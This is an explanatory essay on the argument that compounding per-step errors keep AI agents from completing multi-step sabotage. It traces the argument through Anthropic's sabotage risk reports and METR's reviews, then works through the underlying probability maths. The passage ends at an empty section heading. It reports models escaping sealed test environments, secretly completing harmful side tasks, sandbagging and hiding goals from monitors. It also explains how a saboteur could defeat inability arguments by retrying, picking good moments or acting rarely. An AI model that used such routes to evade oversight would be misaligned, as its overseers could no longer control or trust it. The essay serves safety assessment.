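# Compounding errors as evidence that AI agents cannot carry out multi-step sabotage

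## What the argument says and what it assumes

In AI safety, the compounding argument is that an AI system could not carry out serious sabotage even if it tried, because this takes many steps and a small chance of failure at each step adds up to a large chance of failure over the whole plan. Developers can use the argument, alongside other evidence, to explain why they consider a model safe enough to deploy.

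### Agents, sabotage and safety cases

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions with tools, such as editing files, running programs or sending messages, and using the results to choose its next action. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that agents do this "with little to no human oversight". A mistake or harmful action at one step can therefore pass into the next without anyone catching it.

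Sabotage here means harmful action that an AI system takes on its own initiative against the organisation or systems it works in, and that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, uses the term similarly in its pilot report on sabotage risk, which excludes harm in which a person's malicious intent plays the central part. A criminal using a model to rob a bank would therefore not count as sabotage. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes cases that would, such as an agent corrupting the training data of a safety monitor or leaving the negative findings out of a safety report.

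In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why it believes a system is safe enough for a particular use, and gives the evidence for each step. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method from older industries to catastrophic AI risk. In their version, the developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of deployment is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. The method is difficult to transfer because aviation and nuclear engineers work with stable designs and known ways of failing, while *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes modern AI systems as the opposite. Some developers also avoid the term. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, chose "risk report" because they were describing the level of risk and did not claim to have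 met a target set in advance.

### Where inability fits in

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a safety case can use into four families and illustrate them with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk. In a control argument, the robber could steal it but is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber is able and free to steal it but would not, perhaps because of a strong commitment to the law. In a deference argument, someone hires a security service and takes the manager's word that the diamond is safe; the AI equivalent is a credible AI adviser that vouches for other systems.

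Clymer and colleagues set a demanding standard for inability, which must hold even if the system ran on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. To argue for it, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists the strategies that could lead to disaster and designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins that any system capable of those strategies could also do. The developer then trains the system on demonstrations of the proxy tasks and, if it still fails, concludes that it could not carry out the real strategies either. Clymer and colleagues rate this evidence as practical and potentially strong, but say it scales poorly, since a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

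Balesni and colleagues narrowed the idea for scheming, by which they mean the covert and strategic pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. They split the risk into three factors:

P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(it causes the outcome, given that it will scheme)

"Scheming inability" is the claim that the first factor is low. "Harm inability", their term, is the claim that the last factor is low because the system lacks the skill to do the damage, even when no human tries to prevent it. The compounding argument is an argument for harm inability. According to it, even if the agent wants to do harm and has thought of a plan, it would fail to carry the plan out.

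### The six premises

Written out, the argument needs all of the following:

1. Every route to serious harm takes at least *n* steps.
2. The agent fails at each step with at least some probability.
3. Failures at different steps are close enough to independent that the chances of success multiply.
4. A failed step ends the attempt.
5. The agent gets few attempts.
6. Tests show the agent's true error rate, and will still do so during deployment.

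If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing a 100-step plan is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. That is too high to be reassuring when success would mean a catastrophe. If the agent's inability were the only safeguard, a plan at 99% per step would need 688 steps to meet the 0.1% threshold. At 93% per step, 100 steps would be enough.

Premise 1 fails if there is even one quick way to do serious harm, and Balesni and colleagues grant that a short sequence of actions might suffice for a catastrophe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives two precedents from ordinary software. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike shipped a faulty update that hit 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed bad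 code, sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both were accidents, and Knight's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers chose as the financial threshold for severe harm. Both also began with privileged access, and an agent without such access would first have to get it, which would add steps.

The premise is also hard to establish because it covers every sabotage route. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) rates arguments that a model lacks necessary sub-skills as generally weaker than direct tests of the manipulation attack, because such arguments also assume that the list of sub-skills covers every mechanism the model might use. A list of sabotage routes has the same weakness, because the agent may find one that the analyst left out.

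**Easy steps.** Premise 2 fails if the agent almost never gets the relevant steps wrong. An average error rate on hard programming problems is poor evidence of how often an agent fails to copy a file correctly. The error rate and the step count also have to use the same unit, and Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that no single step count defines a long task. They describe an agent that took 98 actions over 22 minutes in a simulated company but made only two changes outside itself, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. That run could be counted as 98 steps or as two. They add that failures lengthen the log, so a job that needs twenty operations can take eighty, and an *n* taken from such logs will be too high.

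Failures can cluster in the same runs. If an agent misunderstands the job in one run out of a hundred and gets every step wrong, but gets every step right in the other 99, each step succeeds 99% of the time. A 100-step plan then also succeeds 99% of the time, rather than the 37% implied by premise 3.

Real agents seem to fall in between. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 linked subtasks, which the models carried out by calling simulated web services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when given them one at a time. If its failures were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it completed 72.7%. Some of that gap probably comes from the grading, which does not recheck every intermediate subtask in a chain. Wan and colleagues explain the rest by suggesting that a model that handles the early part of a simulated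 environment also tends to handle the later part.

Agents see the results of their actions, so they can notice and fix errors, and when they do, premise 4 does not hold. Suppose an agent gets each step wrong with probability *e* (the per-step error rate) and repairs a share *r* of those errors before they ruin the task (the recovery rate). The fatal error rate is then *e*(1 − *r*) per step. With *e* at 1% and *r* at 80%, the fatal error rate is 0.2%, and a 100-step plan succeeds about 82% of the time.

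Some evidence on the other side comes from Wang and colleagues, who had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. But the sample excluded any run in which an agent caught its mistake and finished the job, so we cannot use these figures to set a value for *r*.

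Repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt is independent and has a 37% chance of success, three attempts raise the chance to about 75%. At 0.1% per attempt, a thousand attempts raise it to 63%. Large deployments can allow that many attempts, since a developer may run millions of copies of one model. One reply is that a failed attempt exposes the agent, and Balesni and colleagues expect that failed attempts to get around safeguards would usually be discovered.

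That reply is reasonable, but it changes what kind of argument this is. An argument from inability should hold even when nobody is watching. If premise 5 is true only because overseers catch the failures, the safety case depends on control, and the developer has to show that the overseers would catch them.

**Misleading or outdated tests.** Premise 6 depends on elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of, and on the model not sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The results must also still hold after testing, but a new scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, retries or several parallel copies) can lower the error rate without any change to the model.

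Developers are also working to make the premise false, because they sell agents on their reliability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* raises the same concern about situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, because greater awareness makes a better product but weakens the inability argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case for a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5, with inability as one of its supporting arguments. According to the paper, any future version is already expected to omit that argument.

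### Upper and lower bounds

A company that buys an agent to process its invoices needs a lower bound on the agent's success, the least it can count on. A safety case needs an upper bound, the most the agent could achieve if it set out to do harm. A tester who allows one attempt, uses a plain scaffold and marks strictly will tend to underestimate the agent. The company can prudently rely on the resulting figure, but relying on it in a safety case would be reckless because it may understate the harm the agent could do.

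Wan and colleagues found a large gap between how often models pass every attempt at a task and how often they pass at least one. GPT-5.4 mini, the weakest model they ranked, passed 68.5% of the time on average across all tasks. It passed all five attempts on only 42% of tasks, which is a sensible figure for a buyer to plan around. But every model in the study, including GPT-5.4 mini, passed at least one of five attempts on more than 85% of tasks, and this is the relevant figure for a saboteur who needs to succeed only once and can tolerate failed attempts.

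Strict marking has a similar effect. On the 20-subtask chains, once they had set aside the simulated environments with suspect tasks, Wan and colleagues counted 219 failed runs. In 169 of them the agent had brought the system into the correct final state and failed only on the answer it handed back. A customer would rightly call those failures. Had the assignment been sabotage, the damage would already have been done. (Two of the simulated environments account for 167 of the 169, so the proportion should not be carried over to other settings.)

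Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in an early test. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) accepts that test results are lower bounds but regards the problem as manageable if decision-makers keep conservative safety margins. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring such a margin by testing the agent on easier versions of the dangerous task. An agent that also fails these is further from being able to do the dangerous task than one that narrowly fails it.

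Even with perfect elicitation, measuring small probabilities takes many trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an evaluation needs 299 independent trials with no harmful results to keep the chance of wrongly clearing an agent with a 1% harm rate below one in twenty. The same formula gives about 3,000 trials for a rate of 0.1%. If each trial is a 100-step sabotage plan, that is about 300,000 steps, all in a realistic copy of the developer's systems.

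A large part of the compounding argument's appeal is that it estimates how often a long plan would succeed without anyone having to run the whole plan. Balesni and colleagues note that when a task is too hard for current models, so that the measured success rate is zero, evaluators can still try to estimate the true rate by breaking the task into smaller steps. A 7% error rate per step is easy to measure with a few hundred short trials, and over 100 steps it implies a success rate below 0.1%. But the short trials don't test whether the plan needs 100 steps, whether the failures are independent, whether the agent would have repaired them, or how many times it could try.

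## How published safety cases have used it

Anthropic has used the compounding argument in reports on its own models. In 2025 the company could cite its models' unreliability on long tasks. By April 2026 the only limits on ability it still relied on were the model's difficulty in acting secretly and in succeeding without trial and error. In August it raised its estimate of the risk.

### Summer 2025: unreliable beyond tens of minutes

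Bowman and colleagues wrote the pilot report as practice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, would require such a case once a model passed a certain level of ability at AI research. Claude Opus 4, the model they examined, had not passed it, so no release depended on the outcome.

Anthropic made three general claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at highly complex tasks, that it could not reliably cover its tracks while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. The compounding argument is part of the first claim. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work, and Anthropic concluded that this "casts doubt on its ability to execute many-step plans". Many of the pathways by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe require such plans.

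The evidence came from published capability tests, informal internal testing and the record of earlier models, which had also been unreliable. Opus 4 made errors even in small programming projects, where Anthropic had tried hardest to bring out its best performance. It sometimes got two-digit arithmetic wrong, called functions that did not exist in common programming libraries, and tried to take payments through account numbers it had invented. Some of these examples support the argument more than others. A call to a missing function stops the program with an error message that an agent can use to correct the line, while money sent to an invented account is harder to get back.

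Anthropic did not give a per-step error rate or a number of steps for the claim, so nobody could calculate the chance that a plan would succeed. It also declined to put a precise probability on the overall risk because it did not think the pathways were well enough understood. In this first use, the compounding argument was a qualitative judgement that a model that makes errors this often would not complete a long plan.

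That judgement supported the case in two ways. In two of the nine pathways, Anthropic counted limited ability as a moderate direct obstacle. A model that had copied itself to an outside server would struggle to fund itself and keep running, and a model that tried to run an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company would struggle to launch it or get useful work out of it. More often the support was indirect, and even in 2025 much of the argument depended on monitoring. An unreliable saboteur would fail visibly, so fairly simple monitoring would be enough, and a handful of clear attempts would lead the company to withdraw the model, modify it heavily or watch it much more closely.

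Anthropic acknowledged that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harm that needs long, reliable and hidden work, but less about one-off actions. It considered a leak of the company's own secrets the least well mitigated pathway. Such a leak takes little skill and no sustained effort, though Anthropic expected it to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways.

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reviewed the pilot with access to the unredacted text and internal evidence. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the claim about unreliability and rated the evidence and reasoning for it as sufficient. It mostly agreed with the claims about concealment and goals, and accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low.

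METR's reviewers did not accept all of Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had cited how easily users could trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign of how little complexity it could handle, and METR replied that this had almost nothing to do with reliability on complex tasks. The reviewers also thought a very expensive scaffold might get Opus 4 through hour-long software tasks reliably, but that even then it would probably fall far short of the ability needed for sabotage. Their agreement therefore rested on the wide margin between what Opus 4 could do and what sabotage would take, so the "tens of minutes" figure did not have to be exactly right.

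That margin was already shrinking when the report came out. Anthropic judged that the pilot's reasoning also applied to Claude Opus 4.1, but not to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, two newer models it had already released.

### February 2026: subtle and hard steps

Anthropic's earlier reporting had been practice, but it had committed to publishing the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The company had promised such a report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that compliance with its policy would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". The report again rated the risk as very low but not negligible.

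Anthropic now made the compounding argument as part of a claim that Opus 4.6 had limited ability both to carry out complex long-term plans and to reason opaquely, meaning without leaving a trace in the text it writes as it works. Anthropic argued that these limits together made ambitious harm very difficult while the company's security and monitoring were in place. Causing a catastrophe through a few acute acts of sabotage would take "a series of subtle and hard steps", and someone would probably catch Opus 4.6 before it completed them. A footnote excludes harm from many small and simple acts, such as quietly doing poor work on safety research, because the argument does not address it.

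If each step must be "subtle" as well as correct, an agent that gets the technical work right can still fail because a monitor or a colleague notices. This lowers its chance of success at every step, but only while the monitors work.

Evidence about long plans had become limited because Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show what the model could not do. On a test of speeding up low-level code, the model achieved a 427-fold improvement with a new scaffold, above the 300-fold mark that the company equated with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In the final count, none of them thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Staff said it still had trouble managing week-long tasks with ordinary ambiguity, changing course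 when it got new information, and keeping track of large codebases.

Anthropic said it was in "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult" and expected models to cross the threshold in the near future. It had wanted to stop depending on this kind of capability assessment for compliance, but the claim about long plans still drew on it.

Direct use of the argument also shrank after the pilot. Anthropic rated the difficulty a copied model would have running itself on an outside server as a moderate obstacle for Opus 4 but a weak one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also no longer listed limited ability as an obstacle to a model running an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company.

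In internal testing, Opus 4.6 made mistakes with dates, ignored tools it had available and accidentally deleted files. Anthropic treated these slips as indirect evidence that the model could not hide a dangerous goal, because hiding one would mean never giving itself away across many tests and monitored conversations. This is still a compounding argument, but the probabilities being multiplied are those of staying hidden in each conversation. The argument does not show that the model would fail to do damage if it tried.

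The evidence about opaque reasoning was more specific. On one set of mathematics problems, Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 2.4 minutes when it could not write out its reasoning, meaning it could solve about half of the problems that take a skilled person that long. Repeating the problem five times in the prompt raised the figure to about 3.3 minutes. If planning sabotage is similar to solving those problems, the model would have to do most of its planning in writing, where a monitor could read it. But mathematics is only a stand-in for sabotage, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not broadly assessed which sabotage tasks a model could do without written reasoning.

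Anthropic repeated the case in its *Risk Report* (2026), the first periodic report under the third version of its policy. In the section on automated research, the company said that Opus 4.6 could perform long-running software engineering tasks "to a high standard". This does not contradict the claim about sabotage, because ordinary engineering does not have to be secret and the company still thought the model was far from able to fully automate research. But readers could no longer infer from ordinary engineering work, as readers of the pilot could, that the model would fail on long tasks.

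METR reviewed this case twice, as Anthropic revised it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the 3 March version, METR agreed with the overall rating and with the claim about opaque reasoning and long plans, but found a significant weakness in the reasoning behind that claim. METR was "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

One of METR's two main objections bears directly on the compounding argument. Its reviewers found "very limited evidence upper-bounding the autonomous capabilities" of Opus 4.6, and called such a bound critical for assessing the risk. They did not think a small staff survey would reliably catch an emerging ability, and they wanted more falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could and could not complete. They had also asked Anthropic to specify which abilities sabotage would require,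 but dropped this point after the company revised its text. Nobody can say how wide the safety margin is without knowing both the limit of the model's abilities and the level sabotage requires. With Opus 4, the margin had seemed wide enough for rough estimates to be sufficient.

METR added that its confidence rested partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities coming to light. This evidence is useful, but it is available only after release, so a developer deciding whether to release its next model can rely on it only to the extent that the new model resembles the released one.

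### April 2026: only secrecy and reliability remain

Two months later, Anthropic gave up most of what was left of the inability argument. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to a small group of customers. Anthropic wrote that the model may be capable of every task the pathways require, given enough computing power while it works, "no monitoring, and the ability to fail and iterate". The company said it would therefore generally stop relying on limits to the model's ability, except its limits in covert action and reliability.

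These conditions are close to the ones that Clymer and colleagues set for an inability argument. By that standard, Anthropic was no longer claiming inability for Mythos Preview. With the phrase "fail and iterate", Anthropic also gave up two premises of the compounding argument. If the agent can try again after a failure, a failed step does not end the attempt, and the agent gets more than a few attempts. Anthropic's remaining claim was about an agent that has to succeed in secret, without trial and error.

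Anthropic had good reason to retreat from this argument. It had described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, and for Mythos Preview it changed this to "hours or days". Because the new model failed less, staff also gave it wider access and checked on it less often. Earlier in the report, Anthropic says it would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical work and if people were heavily involved in reviewing everything the models did. Greater reliability makes both conditions less likely to hold.

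The assessment now rested on estimates of how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. Ability still mattered to both, but only as three narrower skills: opaque reasoning, keeping secrets, and what Anthropic called careful and decisive action.

### Choosing the right moment

Careful and decisive action is the part of the April report closest to the original compounding argument. Several pathways require a model to recognise and act on good opportunities while passing up bad ones, which would end in failure and perhaps discovery. Anthropic had no test designed to measure this ability.

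The skill matters because an agent that chooses when to attempt sabotage can have a much higher chance of success than its average across all opportunities. Suppose an agent would succeed half the time at one opportunity in ten and never at the other nine. Its average success rate is 5%, but if it can tell which opportunity is the good one, its chance of success is 50%.

Anthropic adapted two existing tests in which a model does an ordinary job while secretly completing a harmful side task. It told Mythos Preview to be careful and to attempt the side task only when confident it would not be caught. With the most effective wording, the model attempted only one task in the first test, SHADE-Arena, and succeeded undetected about 35% of the time, well above its usual rate. On the second test, which Anthropic considers closer to its own internal use, the same wording made the model attempt fewer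 tasks and succeed at a smaller share of them.

Anthropic suggested that either the better result was a coincidence or SHADE-Arena makes it easier for a model to judge its chances. Coincidence is plausible, since the result comes from a single task and from the best of several wordings. But a safety case needs to show that the model lacks this judgement, and one good result and one bad one cannot show that.

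The company also considered a saboteur that acts so rarely that testing would probably never catch it. It asked models to perform a harmless action at a specified low rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could do this when the test supplied an obvious source of randomness and a method for using it. Mythos Preview did worse. In more realistic settings without that help, every model's rate fell to zero.

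This second result is better evidence for a safety case, because the test was easier than real sabotage. The models could reason openly about when to act, which a saboteur under monitoring could not safely do. By contrast, scores on the secret-keeping tests may understate how well a real saboteur could keep a secret. In those tests, the secret is in instructions the model has just read, and Anthropic noted that this might make it harder to keep than a goal the model had picked up in training.

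A training error further complicates the evidence on secrecy. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, in which a model learns from rewards, the code that set the reward could see the model's written reasoning. Anthropic thought this might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or reason opaquely, but did not know by how much. Such access can give a model a reason to learn what to leave out of its reasoning, which makes monitors less useful.

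Anthropic reported "some evidence" that Mythos Preview could not reliably pick good moments for covert action or follow a strategy of acting rarely. Across all three skills, it claimed moderately strong evidence that the model could not reliably complete complex covert tasks. It also had moderate confidence that its monitoring would detect the actions most pathways require. It rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

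### Summer 2026: from "very low" to "low"

The rating did not change for the next generation, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are two configurations of one model. Anthropic (2026) rated their alignment risk "very low" in their system card, the document that accompanies a release. The card's summary originally gave the risk as "low", but Anthropic corrected it on 25 June to match the body.

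OpenAI then disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment during an evaluation of hacking ability. This led Anthropic to investigate its own hacking tests, and on 30 July it reported incidents too. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, where it needed several. The missing layers included clear limits in the model's instructions, a process for checking that the environment was sealed, and monitoring that could step in while a model was acting.

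In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", citing the incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. "Model 2" was an internal model, slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 keeps the higher rating, which Anthropic attributes to "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.

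The change reflected a shift in Anthropic's confidence in how models behave and how well it contains them. Anthropic did not say that it had measured a lower error rate or found a shorter route to catastrophe. Since April, its case had depended more heavily on behavior and containment because it had largely stopped relying on limits to what the models could do.

The August report still uses a form of the compounding argument. *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a detailed reading on the forum LessWrong, identifies the report's central claim as being that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. Many of the report's other claims depend on this one, because finding no serious misbehaviour is good evidence that there is little to find if models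 cannot hide it well, but much weaker evidence if they can.

The many-steps argument supports a narrower claim, about misalignment that appears only in particular situations. According to the LessWrong reading, Anthropic lists what a model would have to get right to cause catastrophic harm through one of its eight pathways and concludes that current models are not capable enough. The writer considers this "less of an argument and more of a heuristic". That seems fair if the list comes without success rates. A long list shows that a plan is complicated, but each requirement could be easy for the model, or a model that meets one could be very likely to meet the rest.

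Another part of the report covers harm that people can still undo, other than widespread deliberate underperformance. Anthropic argues there that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that many would be visible to monitors, that the company would detect at least one, and that it would then act in time. The LessWrong reading points out that this argument also requires many things to go right, this time for Anthropic. If each of the four steps held with a probability of 90%, given the ones before it, all four would hold about 66% of the time. Repeated attempts weaken an argument based purely on inability, but they help this one because each attempt is another chance for detection. They help only if detection comes before the damage is permanent, so the claim is limited to reversible harm.

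Anthropic was less confident about a model with severe, undiscovered misalignment across most situations. On the same reading, it thought its safeguards were only somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from such a model, and it relied mainly on such a model being very unlikely to exist. The compounding argument therefore gave the least help with this kind of model, which would also have the most persistent reason to look for a way past the safeguards.

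Outside reaction to the August report was partly about disclosure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found some of the new information alarming but was moderately reassured overall, assuming Anthropic had not left out the worst.

### Inability arguments beyond Anthropic

Google DeepMind's inability case concerns scheming and depends partly on models having limited situational awareness, which is a different inability from failing at a long plan. If a single action can do enormous damage, as the CrowdStrike failure suggests, there may be no long plan in which errors could build up, but an argument that the model cannot scheme would still apply.

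In April 2026, Anthropic could still cite limits on Mythos Preview's secrecy and reliability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published that August, expects to drop inability arguments altogether in its worked safety case for a Gemini 2.5 coding agent.

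## The arithmetic of chained steps

Given a per-step error rate and a number of steps, which Anthropic's pilot report did not supply, the calculation takes one line. Suppose a plan has *n* steps, the agent gets each one wrong with probability *e*, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the plan. The chance of completing it is then

P = (1 − e)^n

For small error rates, P is very close to exp(−ne), where ne is the average number of errors the agent would make if it carried on through all the steps. At a 1% error rate over 100 steps, ne is 1, and the approximation gives 36.8%, compared with 36.6% from the exact formula. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) contains a short proof that the approximation is never too low, because the logarithm of 1 − e is at most −e, so P is at most exp(−ne). The simpler formula therefore gives a valid upper limit on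 the agent's chance of success, provided the steps are independent.

| Success per step | Steps at which P falls below 50% | Steps at which P falls below 0.1% | P over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 66 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 688 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 6,905 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,932 | 69,075 | 99% |

Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible plan about ten times longer, because P depends almost entirely on the product ne.

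The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives a handy version of the rule: doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord was mostly interested in high reliability, and calculates that an agent reaches 99% success only on tasks about one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. A safety case needs the other end of the curve. On the same formula, success falls to 0.1% at about ten times the 50% length, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would still complete roughly one in a thousand ten-hour tasks. (How well this curve fits real agents is the subject of the next section.)

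### Small errors in the error rate

The tenfold rule also means that the answer depends heavily on the estimated error rate. At a 7% error rate per step, an agent completes a 100-step plan about 0.07% of the time, just under the 0.1% threshold. If the true rate is 3.5%, the agent succeeds 2.8% of the time, or about forty times as often. If it is 0.7%, the agent succeeds about half the time.

Sampling error alone can make the estimated success rate over many steps very uncertain. Suppose a tester runs 300 short trials and sees 21 failures, which is 7%. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 4.6% to 10.5%. Over 100 steps, those two error rates imply success rates of 0.9% and 0.002%. These differ by a factor of more than 500, and the higher one is nine times the threshold. More trials would narrow the interval.

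### Lusser's law

The product rule comes from reliability engineering. Høyland and Rausand (1994) recount in *A brief history of reliability* that the first ten V-1 missiles Germany built during the Second World War all exploded on the launching pad or fell short into the English Channel, although the builders had tried to use high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, a mathematician hired as a consultant, worked out that if a system functions only when every component functions, its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities. A missile with enough parts can therefore be unreliable even if every part is good.

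Engineers sometimes call this Lusser's law. According to the US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998), the underlying theory came from Erich Pieruschka, and the rule is more commonly called the formula for a series system, after parts wired in series, where one break stops the current.

Assuming independence is usually the cautious choice for a missile designer. Parts often fail for a shared reason, such as a bad batch of steel, so failures are concentrated in a few missiles and more missiles work than the product of the parts' reliabilities predicts. If a developer used the same calculation as a ceiling on a saboteur's chance of success, shared causes of failure would make that ceiling too low.

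Critics of language models have also used the rule. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and to Dziri and colleagues the argument that long outputs are doomed: if a model has a 1% chance of error on each token (a word or piece of a word), it gets 100 tokens right only 37% of the time. The paper's reply is that errors concentrate in a small number of key tokens, so the formula needs two error rates:

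P ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here *k* is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the much lower rate for the rest.

The same formula works for the steps of a plan, though uneven difficulty does not by itself make a long plan easier. If ten steps out of 100 each fail 10% of the time and the other 90 never fail, the average error rate is still 1%, and P is 35%, slightly below the 37% for equal steps. But adding another hundred easy steps leaves P at 35%, while an analyst who assumed a 1% error rate for every step would expect 13%. So *n* should count only the hard steps, because including file copies and routine commands makes sabotage look more difficult than it is.

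### What per-step rates show without independence

If we drop the assumption of independence, the per-step success rates (p₁, p₂ and so on) only confine P to a range:

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

If the left-hand side is negative, the lower bound is zero. These limits are the Fréchet inequalities. The upper limit holds because an agent cannot get every step right more often than it gets its hardest step right. The lower limit describes the worst case, in which no run contains more than one failed step, so the steps' chances of failure add up.

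For 100 steps at 99% each, the chance that a whole run succeeds can be as low as 0% or as high as 99%. It is 99% in the earlier case of an agent that gets every step wrong in one run out of 100. It is 0% if each of 100 runs contains exactly one error, at a different step each time. Each step still goes right in 99 of the 100 runs, but no run succeeds.

Only the upper limit matters to a safety case, and adding a step lowers it only if the new step is harder than all the others. A developer who wants to show that P is below 0.1%, without assuming anything about dependence, therefore has to find a single step that the agent completes less than once in a thousand tries. That would be a good argument, but the length of the plan would add nothing to it.

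### Which way dependence pushes

With two steps, the effect of dependence is easy to write down:

P = (1 − e)² + c

Here *c* is the covariance between success at the first step and success at the second, which is positive when the two tend to happen together. At 90% per step, P is 81% if the steps are independent and 90% if the agent always gets both right or both wrong.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, expect the opposite. They argue that errors are positively correlated because "a confused agent tends to stay confused", and that agents should therefore degrade faster than simple compounding implies. A confused agent does make more errors, but if any error is fatal, those after the first don't change the outcome. For a given average error rate, the more errors occur in runs that have already failed, the fewer there are to ruin other runs.

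Dependence can still lower P in other ways. An agent's error rate might rise as a run goes on and its record of earlier work gets longer, so error rates measured on short tasks would be too low for a long plan. Wang and colleagues treat the product as only a baseline because dependence can make the true figure much higher or lower.

The per-step success rate may vary between runs, because the agent understands the job better in some of them or the environment happens to be easier. Suppose each run has its own rate *q*, and the steps within a run are independent. P, the probability of completing all *n* steps, is then the average of q^n over all runs. Because q^n curves upward as *q* increases, Jensen's inequality guarantees that P is at least as large as the product of the average per-step rates, which is the average *q* raised to the power *n*.

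When failures cluster in certain runs, multiplying average per-step success rates can greatly underestimate an agent's chance of completing a plan. Suppose an agent makes no errors in nine runs out of ten, and in the tenth gets each step right 90% of the time. Its average success rate per step is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 90% = 99%. If failures were independent, it would complete 37% of 100-step plans. It actually completes about 90% of them, because its errors are confined to one run in ten. With 1,000 steps, the product falls to 0.004%, but the agent still succeeds about 90% of the time.

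Milder variation in the error rate also matters when plans are long. If half the runs have an error rate of 0.5% and the other half 1.5%, the average is still 1%. Over 100 steps, P rises only from 37% to 41%. Over 688 steps, where the product gives 0.1%, P is 1.6%, or sixteen times higher. As plans get longer, a larger share of the successes comes from the runs with the lowest error rates, so the error rate in those runs is a better guide to P than the average is.

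Ord also notes that if some tasks are easier than others per minute of work, the success rate across the whole set falls more slowly with task length than the exponential formula predicts, even if the formula holds exactly for each task. An average over a mixed set may therefore be a poor guide to a particular sabotage plan, which could be one of the easier tasks.

### Evidence that failures cluster

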